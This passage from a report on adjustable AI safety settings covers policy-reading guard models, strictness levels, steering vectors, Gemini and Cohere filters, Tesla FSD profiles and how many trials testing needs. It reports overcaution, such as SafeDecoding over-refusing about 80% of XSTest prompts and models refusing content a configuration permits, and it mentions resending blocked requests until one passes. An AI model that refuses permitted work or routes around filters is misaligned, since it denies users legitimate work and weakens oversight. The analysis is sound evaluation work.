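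The gain is much larger on CoSApien, but CoSApien may be a weaker test of flexibility than it looks. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) points out that policies like CoSApien's can directly contradict the categories a guard model learned in training. But Llama Guard 3, which learned a fixed list of categories, scored 84%, so most of the correct verdicts probably agree with common safety norms.

OpenAI released two guards in October 2025 that reason from a policy supplied at run time. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them to developers who don't have enough samples to train a good classifier for each risk, as is the case for anyone with a rare setting. OpenAI's accompanying report on the two guards, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), describes a test with several policies at once, where a guard gets credit only if it labels a text correctly under all of them. The larger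 guard did this for 46.3% of texts, the smaller for 43.6%, GPT-5 with reasoning for 43.2%, and the general-purpose model from which OpenAI trained the larger guard for 32.5%. These figures are averages over OpenAI's own policies, and the report gives no separate figure for policies that were new to the guards. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, so reading a policy can replace missing data, but with some loss of accuracy.

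### Exceptions and invented terms

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, June 2026) tested models on longer policies at three levels of difficulty. The easiest policies contain about 16 separate rules. The next level adds exceptions, which can waive a rule, and conditions, which can tighten one. At the hardest level, the policy uses a fictional framework with its own concepts and vocabulary, all defined in the text, so the model can't rely on what it already knows about harm. At each level, the model has to list every rule that a conversation breaks. The table shows how often the list was exactly right.

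| Model | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Requiring an exact list is a strict test, because one mistake among 33 rules makes the whole answer wrong. By a rough estimate from the published disagreement rates, GPT-5.5 misjudged about 4% of rules both when they were separate and when there were exceptions and conditions, and between 6% and 9% in the invented frameworks. The share of its lists that were exactly right therefore fell from 54% to 35% mainly because the policies grew from 16 rules to 29. The invented frameworks added only about four more rules, but the error per rule rose by half or more.

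OpenAI's guard could apply most rules when the researchers supplied them one at a time with the relevant exceptions attached, but it could rarely combine all the rules in a policy. Checking rules one at a time takes more computation because each rule needs its own pass.

More reasoning helped most where the policy was least familiar. On a more lenient measure that accepts nearly correct lists, GPT-5.5's highest reasoning effort beat its lowest by 14.5 points in the invented frameworks and by 5.5 points with exceptions and conditions. Reasoning effort made little difference with separate rules. Common errors included treating a quoted or negated statement as the chatbot's own view and applying an exception because one phrase resembled its trigger.

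### Strict, moderate and loose

Written policies can also vary in strictness. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) had people grade prompts and replies on a five-step scale from benign to extreme. A strict setting allows only benign content, a moderate one also allows low-risk content, and a loose one forbids only the two worst grades. For guards that output a probability, the researchers tuned a separate cut-off for each setting. They gave general-purpose models written criteria instead. The last row of the table, which is not from the study, gives the F1 that a guard would get by flagging everything.

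| Guard | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, on prompts | 83.0% | 75.2% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5, on prompts | 71.0% | 77.6% | 71.3% |
| FlexGuard, on prompts | 84.0% | 83.1% | 78.3% |
| WildGuard, on replies | 66.7% | 54.5% | 74.6% |
| Flagging everything | 66.7% | 54.5% | 40.0% |

Ding and colleagues take the swings in F1 as evidence that existing guards are brittle when strictness changes. But part of the fall under loose settings occurs simply because fewer test items count as unsafe, a quarter compared with half under the strict setting. F1 tends to drop when the category being detected becomes rarer.

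WildGuard failed in a worse way, though this is hard to see from its F1 scores. At the strict and moderate settings, its scores match those of a guard that flags everything. WildGuard could apparently pick out severe content but not tell mild content from benign, so the best available cut-off blocked everything. A deployer who chose the strict setting would have had no violations, but also no usable replies.

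FlexGuard, Ding and colleagues' own guard, learns to give a risk score from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no. The deployer changes the setting by moving the cut-off, for example from 60 to 20, so the model doesn't have to interpret the word "strict". This worked better at every setting they tried. However, its training covered the whole scale, using scores from a language model that agreed with human graders on about 72% of prompts and 65% of replies.

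Jiang and colleagues tested more directly whether stricter guidelines produce stricter verdicts. They had a language model write pairs of guidelines for the same category, one stricter than the other, and checked whether CSRM rated a reply as less safe under the stricter one. It did so in 78% of pairs from one dataset and 65% from another. Guessing would give 50%, and Llama without the extra training scored about 60% on both datasets. Some of the misses may be due to faulty pairs, since the language model did not always make the guidelines stricter when asked. People who checked 100 of the pairs agreed with the intended order in 85.

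### Numbers in the prompt

Some language models take numerical settings directly. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applied the method used with robots, labelling the data and then asking for an outcome. Separate reward models score each training reply, for instance on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the program writes the scores into the prompt. The language model learns to produce a reply that fits the scores. At run time, the user's preferences determine the scores in the prompt. The method needed about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning with several objectives.

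Like target returns, it also has trouble with extreme and impossible requests. *Which Preferences to Train On?* notes that a developer must know the range of each reward in advance.

*Which Preferences to Train On?*, from October 2026, uses preference weights instead. A prompt might begin "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and the model trains by reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of the rewards. The paper compares training distributions, a rare direct test of how training coverage affects a language model's setting. One version drew most weights from near the middle of the range. The formula for that distribution implies that a weight above 0.9 on a given objective came up about once in 1,100 draws. Another version favoured the ends of the range, and weights above 0.9 came up about once in five draws.

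Training with weights near the middle of the scale was enough to reach a good range of trade-offs between harmlessness and helpfulness. The same approach made the range collapse for humour and helpfulness, and training with weights near the ends restored it. A setting can therefore work at weights rarely seen in training, but a developer can't tell in advance for which objectives it will.

The paper's own method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution after each round of training, shifting it towards the weights at which the current model scores lowest. It gave the best set of trade-offs on most tasks, with the largest gains where a fixed distribution had left the model undertrained. It took 8.95 hours on a graphics processor, less than half the time of the fastest other method. As with the simulated robots, a good set of trade-offs doesn't prove that each request produces the matching trade-off.

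Developers can also train one model for each objective and average the models' parameters in the requested proportions, instead of putting the weights in the prompt. This works if behaviour changes roughly in line with the parameters. *PEO* (2025) extrapolates past the trained models and reports better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than averaging achieved. Its developers searched for good combinations, though, so the result is evidence that some useful models lie outside the trained range, but doesn't show that a user could pick any value there.

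Helpfulness and harmlessness may not be separable objectives. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) raised the reward for helpfulness before training, not at run time, and the resulting models were both more helpful and more harmful.

### Scaling an internal direction

Another kind of numeric setting acts inside the network. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, h. An engineer collects these for texts that show a trait, such as refusing, and for texts that don't, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction, v, often called a steering vector. At run time, the program changes the layer's output to

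h + α × v

where α is the strength. A larger α should produce more of the trait, and a negative one less.

The user can set α to any number, and the method doesn't specify the range in which it works. No direction is added during ordinary training, so the network has been trained only at α = 0. Small values of α work because small changes don't disrupt the network much.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measured how strongly Qwen3.5-27B could be steered before its replies became incoherent, using directions added to the first 16 layers. At a strength of 1, all 313 replies passed a coherence test. At 3, only 63 passed, and at 5, only 4. Other networks and layers would have different limits.

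Engineers therefore tune the strength for each direction. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tests whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, on five questions each. It keeps the combination of strength and layer that expresses the trait most while coherence averages at least 75 out of 100, then searches around that strength in steps of 0.1. This yields one good strength and a narrow tested range around it, which falls well short of a setting that users could adjust freely.

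Steering can reduce fluency even in ordinary use. Across the trials in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 when the researchers instead described the wanted behaviour in the prompt. However, steering matched or beat prompting on some personality traits.

The effect of steering also varies between inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews work from 2024 in which a steering vector had a strong effect on some inputs, almost none on others, and the opposite effect on the rest. Slightly rewording a prompt could weaken the effect. Average caution over many prompts can rise smoothly with steering strength while replies to some prompts become less cautious.

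Collapsed text makes the response curve hard to interpret, because a string of repeated words is neither a refusal nor an answer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), which tests strengths from 0 to 20 on directions related to refusal, removes such replies before calculating the refusal rate. It drops any reply that is under five tokens long, repeats one token more than 15 times in a row, or is very improbable under the unsteered model. An engineer who adopts this filter should also report how many replies it removed, because at high strengths the curve could be based on only a few replies.

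A model that writes fluently may still refuse too many requests. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) compares SafeInfer and SafeDecoding, two methods that make a model safer as it generates text, using XSTest, a set of prompts that tests for exaggerated caution. Llama 2, a model from 2023, was overcautious on 17.8% of the prompts with neither method, 20.1% with SafeInfer and about 80% with SafeDecoding. SafeDecoding would look successful if only harmful replies were counted.

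### Understanding the words against learned defaults

One reason to expect safety settings to hold at unfamiliar values is that a model can infer what a new policy means from its general knowledge of language. This argument is strongest when the policy names a new topic in ordinary words and states explicitly what it allows or forbids. Some of the best evidence comes from Hoover and colleagues, whose DynaBench training policies include no standard list of harms. Training on these policies alone still raised Qwen3-4B's score on WildGuard, a conventional safety test, from 41.0% to 68.0%, so the model had learned something about applying rules that carried over to a subject the rules didn't cover. Training on safety data raised the score further, to 79.6%. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a system in which several models debate a text using a supplied policy, and reports strong results on Wikipedia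 vandalism after a change of reference text and no new training.

The reason for caution is that a model also follows habits from training when the policy doesn't cover a case. Jiang and colleagues showed this by changing one rule at a time. They took replies that broke exactly one category, and CSRM flagged 84% of them under the full policy. When they deleted that category, so that the policy no longer forbade the replies, CSRM still flagged 72%. When they replaced it with a sentence explicitly allowing the content, CSRM flagged only 14%. Some replies may have touched on a neighbouring category, but the contrast with explicit permission is too large for that to be the main reason. CSRM's training included policies with missing categories, yet its old habits still decided most of these cases. A deployer who wants to permit something should say so in the policy, because deleting the ban has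 little effect.

When a policy contradicts itself, users can't tell from its wording which clause will take effect. Given a policy that both forbade and allowed the same content, CSRM flagged 83% of replies about financial crime, 32% of those about violence and 9% of those that invaded privacy. With only the ban in place, it had flagged about 95% in each group.

Reasoning doesn't always help a model depart from its defaults. GuardReasoner, a guard model trained to reason about standard safety categories, scored 51.1% on DynaBench when it answered immediately and 22.0% when it reasoned first. Its reasoning may have steered it back to the harms covered in its training. DynaGuard, which was trained to reason about varied policies, did slightly better with reasoning than without. GPT-5.5's gains on invented frameworks also suggest that reasoning helps when training hasn't restricted it to one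 list of harms.

When a model follows its default instead of its configuration, the failure is more harmful if the configuration is stricter than the default. If a games company permits violence and the model still refuses, the company doesn't get the scene it wanted. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this kind of caution in CoSAlign, which was less likely to produce content from the three held-out categories when a configuration forbade them, but also somewhat less controllable on configurations about them. The Arab publisher's configuration is stricter than the default because it forbids alcohol, which ordinary safety training permits. Asked for a story about someone who opens a bar, the less restricted Llama wrote about cold beer and wine, despite the configuration and five examples in its prompt. The CoSAlign version had the owner serve juice, coffee and tea. Most of the tests above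 involve content that models already treat as harmful, so they provide more evidence about loosening a default than about tightening one.

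## Adjustable safety in products, and how to test it

Companies already sell AI systems with adjustable safety settings. Some settings change a separate filter, and others change the model's instructions, an agent's permissions or how a car drives. How a setting can fail and how much testing it needs depend on what it changes.

### Where the setting acts

Google's *Safety settings* lists adjustable filters for its Gemini models, covering harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to bypass the filters. Each filter rates the probability that a text is unsafe as negligible, low, medium or high, and the developer chooses which ratings to block. "Block few" blocks only texts rated high, "Block some" also blocks those rated medium, and "Block most" also blocks those rated low. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, the filters are off unless the developer turns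 them on.

Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide to the company's cloud platform, describes the filters as a barrier that doesn't directly influence the model. The threshold therefore changes what reaches the user but not what Gemini writes.

Cohere, a company that sells language models to businesses, puts the setting in the model's instructions instead. Cohere's *Safety Modes* describes a strict mode and a default called contextual mode. Choosing strict mode adds text that tells the model to reject requests for violent, hateful or sexual content and to avoid profanity. The contextual text permits information and creative writing on the same subjects, as long as they couldn't lead to harm. The model has to interpret this text, as it does any written safety configuration, but Cohere can train and test on both versions because there are only two. A configuration written by a customer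 may be new to the model.

Permissions limit what an agent can do rather than what it tries to do. The deployer of a coding agent might let it read every file in a project but require a person's approval before it deletes one. If a separate program enforces this rule, the agent can't delete a file without approval, even if it misreads its instructions. If the rule appears only in the prompt, it is an instruction like Cohere's, and the model may fail to follow it.

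Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human driver supervises. The owner's manual section *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes five speed profiles: Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. The car drives under the speed limit in Sloth and matches the flow of traffic in Standard. In Mad Max, it drives faster and changes lanes more often than in Hurry. The manual doesn't specify whether the profile is an input to the network that drives the car, as in a conditioned policy, or a rule that another program applies afterwards.

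Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, a copy of Tesla's release notes, describes an update that let drivers use a scroll wheel to choose a profile instead of setting a precise speed offset. InsideEVs' *Tesla’s FSD Is Finally Approved In Europe. Only Not Everywhere Yet* reports, from second-hand accounts of test rides, that the European version has a maximum speed and an offset instead of profiles. A driver can check a numerical offset against the speedometer. A profile described as "faster than Hurry" specifies only an order, so a test can show that it changes speed in the wrong direction but not by the wrong amount.

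### Why a stricter filter can only block more

A filter with a fixed score has a property that a conditioned policy lacks. Let s(x) be the score of a text x, and let t be the threshold, so that the filter blocks x if s(x) ≥ t. A stricter setting uses a lower threshold, u. Any text with a score of at least t also has a score of at least u, so

{x : s(x) ≥ t} ⊆ {x : s(x) ≥ u}

The stricter setting blocks everything that the looser one blocks, and perhaps more. This holds even if the score is inaccurate or the developer has never used the threshold before. Rarity in training can make the score less accurate, but it can't make a stricter setting block less than a looser one.

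Suppose a filter rates 1,000 replies, of which 39 are harmful. It rates 10 replies high (9 of them harmful), 30 medium (15 harmful), 60 low (10 harmful) and 900 negligible (5 harmful).

| Threshold | Replies delivered | Harmful replies delivered | Harmless replies blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1,000 | 39 | 0 |
| Block few | 990 | 30 | 1 |
| Block some | 960 | 15 | 16 |
| Block most | 900 | 5 | 66 |

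The number of harmful replies delivered falls at each step. With a worse score, the number might stay the same, but it could never rise.

With a conditioned policy, the setting changes the output itself. The delivery robot takes one route when asked for a cost of 20 and another when asked for 5, but the method doesn't guarantee that the second route is safer. For example, Constrained Decision Transformer had a higher cost on Ant-Circle at a limit of 20 than at 40. A guard model that reads a written policy has no such guarantee either, because changing the policy can change the score of every text.

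For a single action, permissions have the same property as filters, since removing a permission never unblocks anything. But over a whole task, an agent may respond to a blocked action by trying another. If an engineer bans the robot from the main street, it will take the back lane, where it may make more close passes.

### What can still go wrong with a filter

A filter may measure the wrong thing. Gemini's filters, for example, normally block content based on the probability that it is unsafe, not on how severe the harm would be. Google compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up." The first might get a higher probability of being unsafe, although many people would consider the second more severe. A threshold between their ratings would then block the first sentence and allow the second.

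On the cloud platform, developers who set the threshold in code also use a severity score by default, but the web console doesn't offer that option. Two developers who choose the same level could therefore have different replies blocked.

The strictest threshold may also be too loose. In the table, five harmful replies are rated negligible, so they get through at every setting. A developer who needs fewer harmful replies has no stricter setting to choose, short of turning the system off.

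The guarantee also assumes that the texts stay the same, but people react when a filter blocks something. Google's error message for a blocked request ends with "modify your input and retry." Suppose an application resends each blocked request until a reply gets through. Every user then receives a reply, so the number who receive harmful text depends on the harmful share of the replies that pass. If all 60 replies rated low had been harmless, this share would be 5 in 960, or 0.52%, under "Block some" and 5 in 900, or 0.56%, under "Block most". The stricter setting would slightly increase the number of users who receive harmful text.

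Blocking can also cause harm. Someone who asks what to do after swallowing a cleaning product needs an answer, and a filter for dangerous content might withhold it. In robotics, a blocked action needs a substitute, and stopping is not always safe. A robot whose filter makes it halt in the middle of a road crossing may cause an accident.

### When the chosen setting is not the one that applies

Gemini has some protections that users can't turn off, even when they disable every adjustable filter. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes built-in protections against severe harms such as child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Another fixed filter blocks replies that risk exposing sensitive personal data, such as financial account numbers. A security company that selects "off" may therefore still have some requests blocked. The system is then more cautious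 than the company requested, but Google documents this clearly.

Cohere's system can apply a less strict safety setting than the developer chose. When a request includes tools or documents, the system always uses contextual mode. If a school selects strict mode for a homework assistant and later connects it to history texts, the assistant switches to contextual mode, which permits descriptions of violence that strict mode forbids. Cohere describes this override in its documentation but doesn't mention an error or warning when it happens. A developer who tested strict mode before adding the documents would have tested a setting that the finished product doesn't use.

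Developers who leave a setting at its default can also be wrong about which value applies. In mid-2026, a guide to Google's cloud platform listed two conflicting defaults. According to one passage, the filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, but the instructions for sending a request to Gemini 2.5 Flash marked "block medium and above" as the default. Developers can avoid this problem by setting every threshold explicitly.

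A setting can keep its name while its effect changes. Google doesn't update the adjustable filters for a model it has already released, but it may change them for the next version. Cohere rewrote its instructions for newer models. The older text for the strict setting told the model to refer people seeking medical, legal or financial advice to a professional, and to reject attempts to override its safety constraints. The newer text has neither instruction. Tesla's 2025 update gave the driving profile a stronger effect, so the car may have driven differently even for drivers who kept the same profile.

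How a Tesla drives depends on the profile, but also on navigation data, the posted limit, the speed of nearby vehicles and records from other Teslas. Finland's transport authority, Traficom, says that in Europe the car may adapt its speed to the surrounding traffic when the detected speed limit is uncertain. The profile also stays selected for the next trip, so a driver who chooses Mad Max for an empty motorway will still have it on the way to school the next morning unless they change it.

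### Missing results for each setting

Google, Cohere and Tesla describe their settings but don't give measured results for each setting. Cohere illustrates its two modes with a single question, about how people died of the plague. Strict mode refuses to give the details, while contextual mode provides them. The example shows that the setting can change a reply, but not how often it does or how often strict mode lets forbidden content through. Google advises developers to test carefully but doesn't report how often each threshold misses harmful content or wrongly blocks text. Researchers have published more results, such as Ding and colleagues' scores for guard models under strict, moderate and loose settings.

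Safety results for each setting would matter most in driving, where the harm is physical and the regulator collects crash reports. The clearest documented link between a driving profile and a specific behaviour comes from a Tesla recall. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) covers 53,822 cars whose software could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Drivers had to enable the function in the profile settings, and the car used it only if it detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. According to The Drive's *Tesla recalls 54000 cars with FSD Beta for rolling through stop signs*, both the "Average" and the "Assertive" profiles allowed rolling stops, so drivers could get them without choosing the most aggressive style. Tesla knew of no resulting crashes and disabled the function with a software update.

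Later records contain much less about profiles. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD, covering about 2.9 million vehicles (NHTSA, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). The regulator had 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Later that month, it asked Tesla for information about Mad Max. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) links this request to drivers' social media posts that cars in this mode could exceed speed limits. The crash and injury figures cover FSD as a whole, so they provide no evidence about Mad Max in particular.

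In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent to Tesla in December, NHTSA asks for 33 pieces of information about each incident, including the software version, the speed at the first alert, and whether the driver had bought FSD, subscribed to it or had a free trial. The list does not include the speed profile. NHTSA also asks for the miles driven with FSD engaged, but not broken down by profile. It does request the vehicles' data logs, which may record the profile, so investigators might be able to recover it for individual incidents.

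Public crash reports have similar limits. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* defines the fields in the regulator's public data. Those describing the automation system cover its hardware, its software and the type of system engaged, and companies can ask NHTSA to keep the version details confidential. NHTSA also cautions that the totals aren't adjusted for how far the cars have driven. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report that redactions still restrict what the public can learn from these records.

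Tesla's *Article 39*, a summary of safety studies, reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. The safety researcher Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, argues that an earlier set of Tesla's figures supports no useful conclusion. Even if the new figures are correct, they don't show whether one FSD profile is safer than another, because they compare FSD with human drivers.

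Adding the profile to each crash report would not be enough to compare their safety, because drivers choose different profiles for different roads. Suppose that all profiles are equally safe, and that cars have 4 crashes per million miles in cities and 1 on motorways. If 80% of the miles driven in Sloth are in cities, Sloth will have 3.4 crashes per million miles. If 20% of the miles driven in Mad Max are in cities, Mad Max will have 1.6. Sloth would look about twice as dangerous. A fair comparison needs the miles driven in each profile on each type of road, ideally in similar traffic and weather.

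### A test for an adjustable setting

The experiments with robots and language models suggest a test that a vendor could run before selling an adjustable system:

1. Train a copy of the system without some values of the setting. Leave out a few single values, a wider block in the middle and a stretch at each end.
2. Run this copy at the trained values, the withheld values and both ends of the range that users will have. Use the same situations at every value.
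3. Plot the amount of harm and the amount of useful work against the setting.
4. Compare each value with the next stricter one, to check that harm doesn't rise.
5. Count severe outcomes separately at each value.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 on the version for sale, which the vendor can train on every value.

Testing the copy in step 1 shows how well the training method works at values withheld from training. Without that test, a good response curve might mean only that the vendor trained on every value tested. These results apply to the method, not the final product, so the product needs its own test. A customer can't withhold training data but can run the other steps.

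For a fair comparison, the middle block and the end stretches should extend equally far from the nearest trained values. Training a separate system only for the strictest value would help show whether that value is achievable.

Step 4 is necessary because rank correlation can be positive over the whole range even if harm rises at the strict end. The number of trials depends on how much the results vary. Suppose the robot's close passes have a standard deviation of 4 per round, and the engineer wants to detect a difference of 1 between neighbouring settings. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each setting needs about

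n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4² / 1² ≈ 250 rounds

Running both settings through identical simulated traffic reduces the number of rounds needed. If the traffic accounts for three quarters of the variance, that share cancels out of the comparison, and about 63 rounds are enough.

Written configurations have no natural order, but an engineer can create one by adding a ban to an existing policy, which makes the new policy stricter than the old one. If the model then produces more of the content that the old policy already banned, the setting has moved it in the wrong direction.

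### How many trials severe outcomes need

Severe outcomes are rare, so a test can easily miss them. If a system fails in a share p of trials, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. To show that failures occur in fewer than 0.1% of trials, an engineer needs about 3,000 trials without a single failure.

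This number applies to one value of one setting, and the total grows quickly when users can combine several settings. The table gives the number of trials needed for a bound of 0.1% at each tested combination.

| What the vendor tests | Combinations | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| One setting with ten levels | 10 | 30,000 |
| Three settings with ten levels each, changed one at a time | 28 | 84,000 |
| Three settings, with every pair of levels tested together once | 100 | 300,000 |
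| Three settings, with every combination | 1,000 | 3,000,000 |

Changing one setting at a time would miss a failure that occurs only when two settings are both strict. Testing every pair of settings together would catch that failure but leave 90% of the combinations untried. A language model can produce three million replies, but a person or an automated system still has to judge them. If one delivery round takes an hour, three million rounds would occupy a robot for more than 340 years, so a vendor would need a simulator and evidence that it resembles real streets.

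These totals are minimums. After one failure in 3,000 trials, the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.16%, and bringing it back to 0.1% takes about 4,750 trials in total, with no further failures. Even systems that meet the limit will often need these extra trials. A system with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

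The confidence level also applies to each combination separately. If all 1,000 combinations failed in exactly 0.1% of trials, about 50 would still have a clean record by luck. To be 95% confident about all of them at once, the vendor would need about 9,900 clean trials for each, or 9.9 million in total.

The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Rewording 100 prompts to make 3,000 may add little information, and the bound for 100 trials is 3%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent ones.

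A fixed filter needs far fewer trials than a conditioned policy, which needs new trials at each value because its outputs change with the setting. With a fixed filter, the engineer can rate 3,000 replies once and apply every threshold to the same ratings. If no harmful reply gets through at one threshold, none gets through at a stricter one, so the same bound holds there too. Google's BLOCK_NONE setting supports this kind of test by turning off automatic blocking while still returning the ratings, but not every customer of the cloud platform can use it.

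Even a very large fleet may not drive enough miles to show that a rarely used driving profile is safe. Showing that a profile has less than one fatal crash per 100 million miles would take 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Tesla reports that cars drove nearly 2 billion miles with FSD in 2025, so a profile used for less than about 15% of those miles would not have reached 300 million that year. Near misses and hard braking are more frequent, so they can show differences in safety between profiles sooner, but only if they predict serious crashes equally well in every profile.

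### What to do with an untested value

Users will sometimes request a value that the vendor hasn't tested. The vendor can refuse the request, replace the value with a tested one, add an outside check, or accept the value and warn the user.

Refusing some settings makes the system's limits clear. In April 2024, the text adventure game AI Dungeon had three safety levels. Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* explains that ChatGPT worked only at the two stricter levels, so players who wanted the "Mature" level had to use another model. Cohere's newer models likewise don't let users turn the safety modes off. But a user who wants more caution than the vendor has tested may settle for a looser setting or a product with no safety setting.

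Replacing an untested value with the nearest tested one is convenient, but the replacement may be looser than the value requested. If the vendor has tested cost limits of 10, 20 and 40, a request for 18 should become 10, even though 20 is closer. A request for 60 can safely become 40, which is stricter. But no tested value is strict enough for a request for 5, and using 10 would allow twice as many close passes as the user was willing to accept. The vendor should refuse that request or ask the user to agree to 10. Cohere's switch from strict to contextual mode also replaces a setting with a looser one, and an error message would be safer.

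This rule is harder to apply to written configurations. A vendor could compare the topics that two policies forbid, but neither policy is stricter if one bans alcohol and the other bans gambling. Offering only a fixed set of tested policies avoids the problem but removes the flexibility that written configurations are supposed to provide.

A product can allow an untested value and use a check outside the model to limit the damage if the model doesn't follow it. Google recommends combining its filters with written instructions to the model, and robots can use a program that rejects actions it estimates to be too unsafe. The check has to cover the harm in question. None of Gemini's adjustable filters covers alcohol, so they would not help the Arab publisher whose policy forbids it. The check must also be tested at the requested level of strictness. In the robot experiments, CAPS checked every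 action and still exceeded the strictest limits on more than half of the tasks.

Warning the user is the easiest option for the vendor, but it leaves the user with the most work. Cohere cautions that its safety modes are not optimised for its Command A Reasoning model when reasoning is on, and advises customers to monitor it closely in sensitive contexts. Without measured failure rates, customers can't tell whether strict mode fails in one reply in 10 or one in 10,000, so they can't decide how much monitoring is enough. A more useful warning would give the nearest tested values on either side of the user's setting, with the failure rate and number of trials for each. Someone sending the robot past a school could then see that the vendor had tested a limit of 10 but nothing stricter, and choose another route or wait until the children had gone home.
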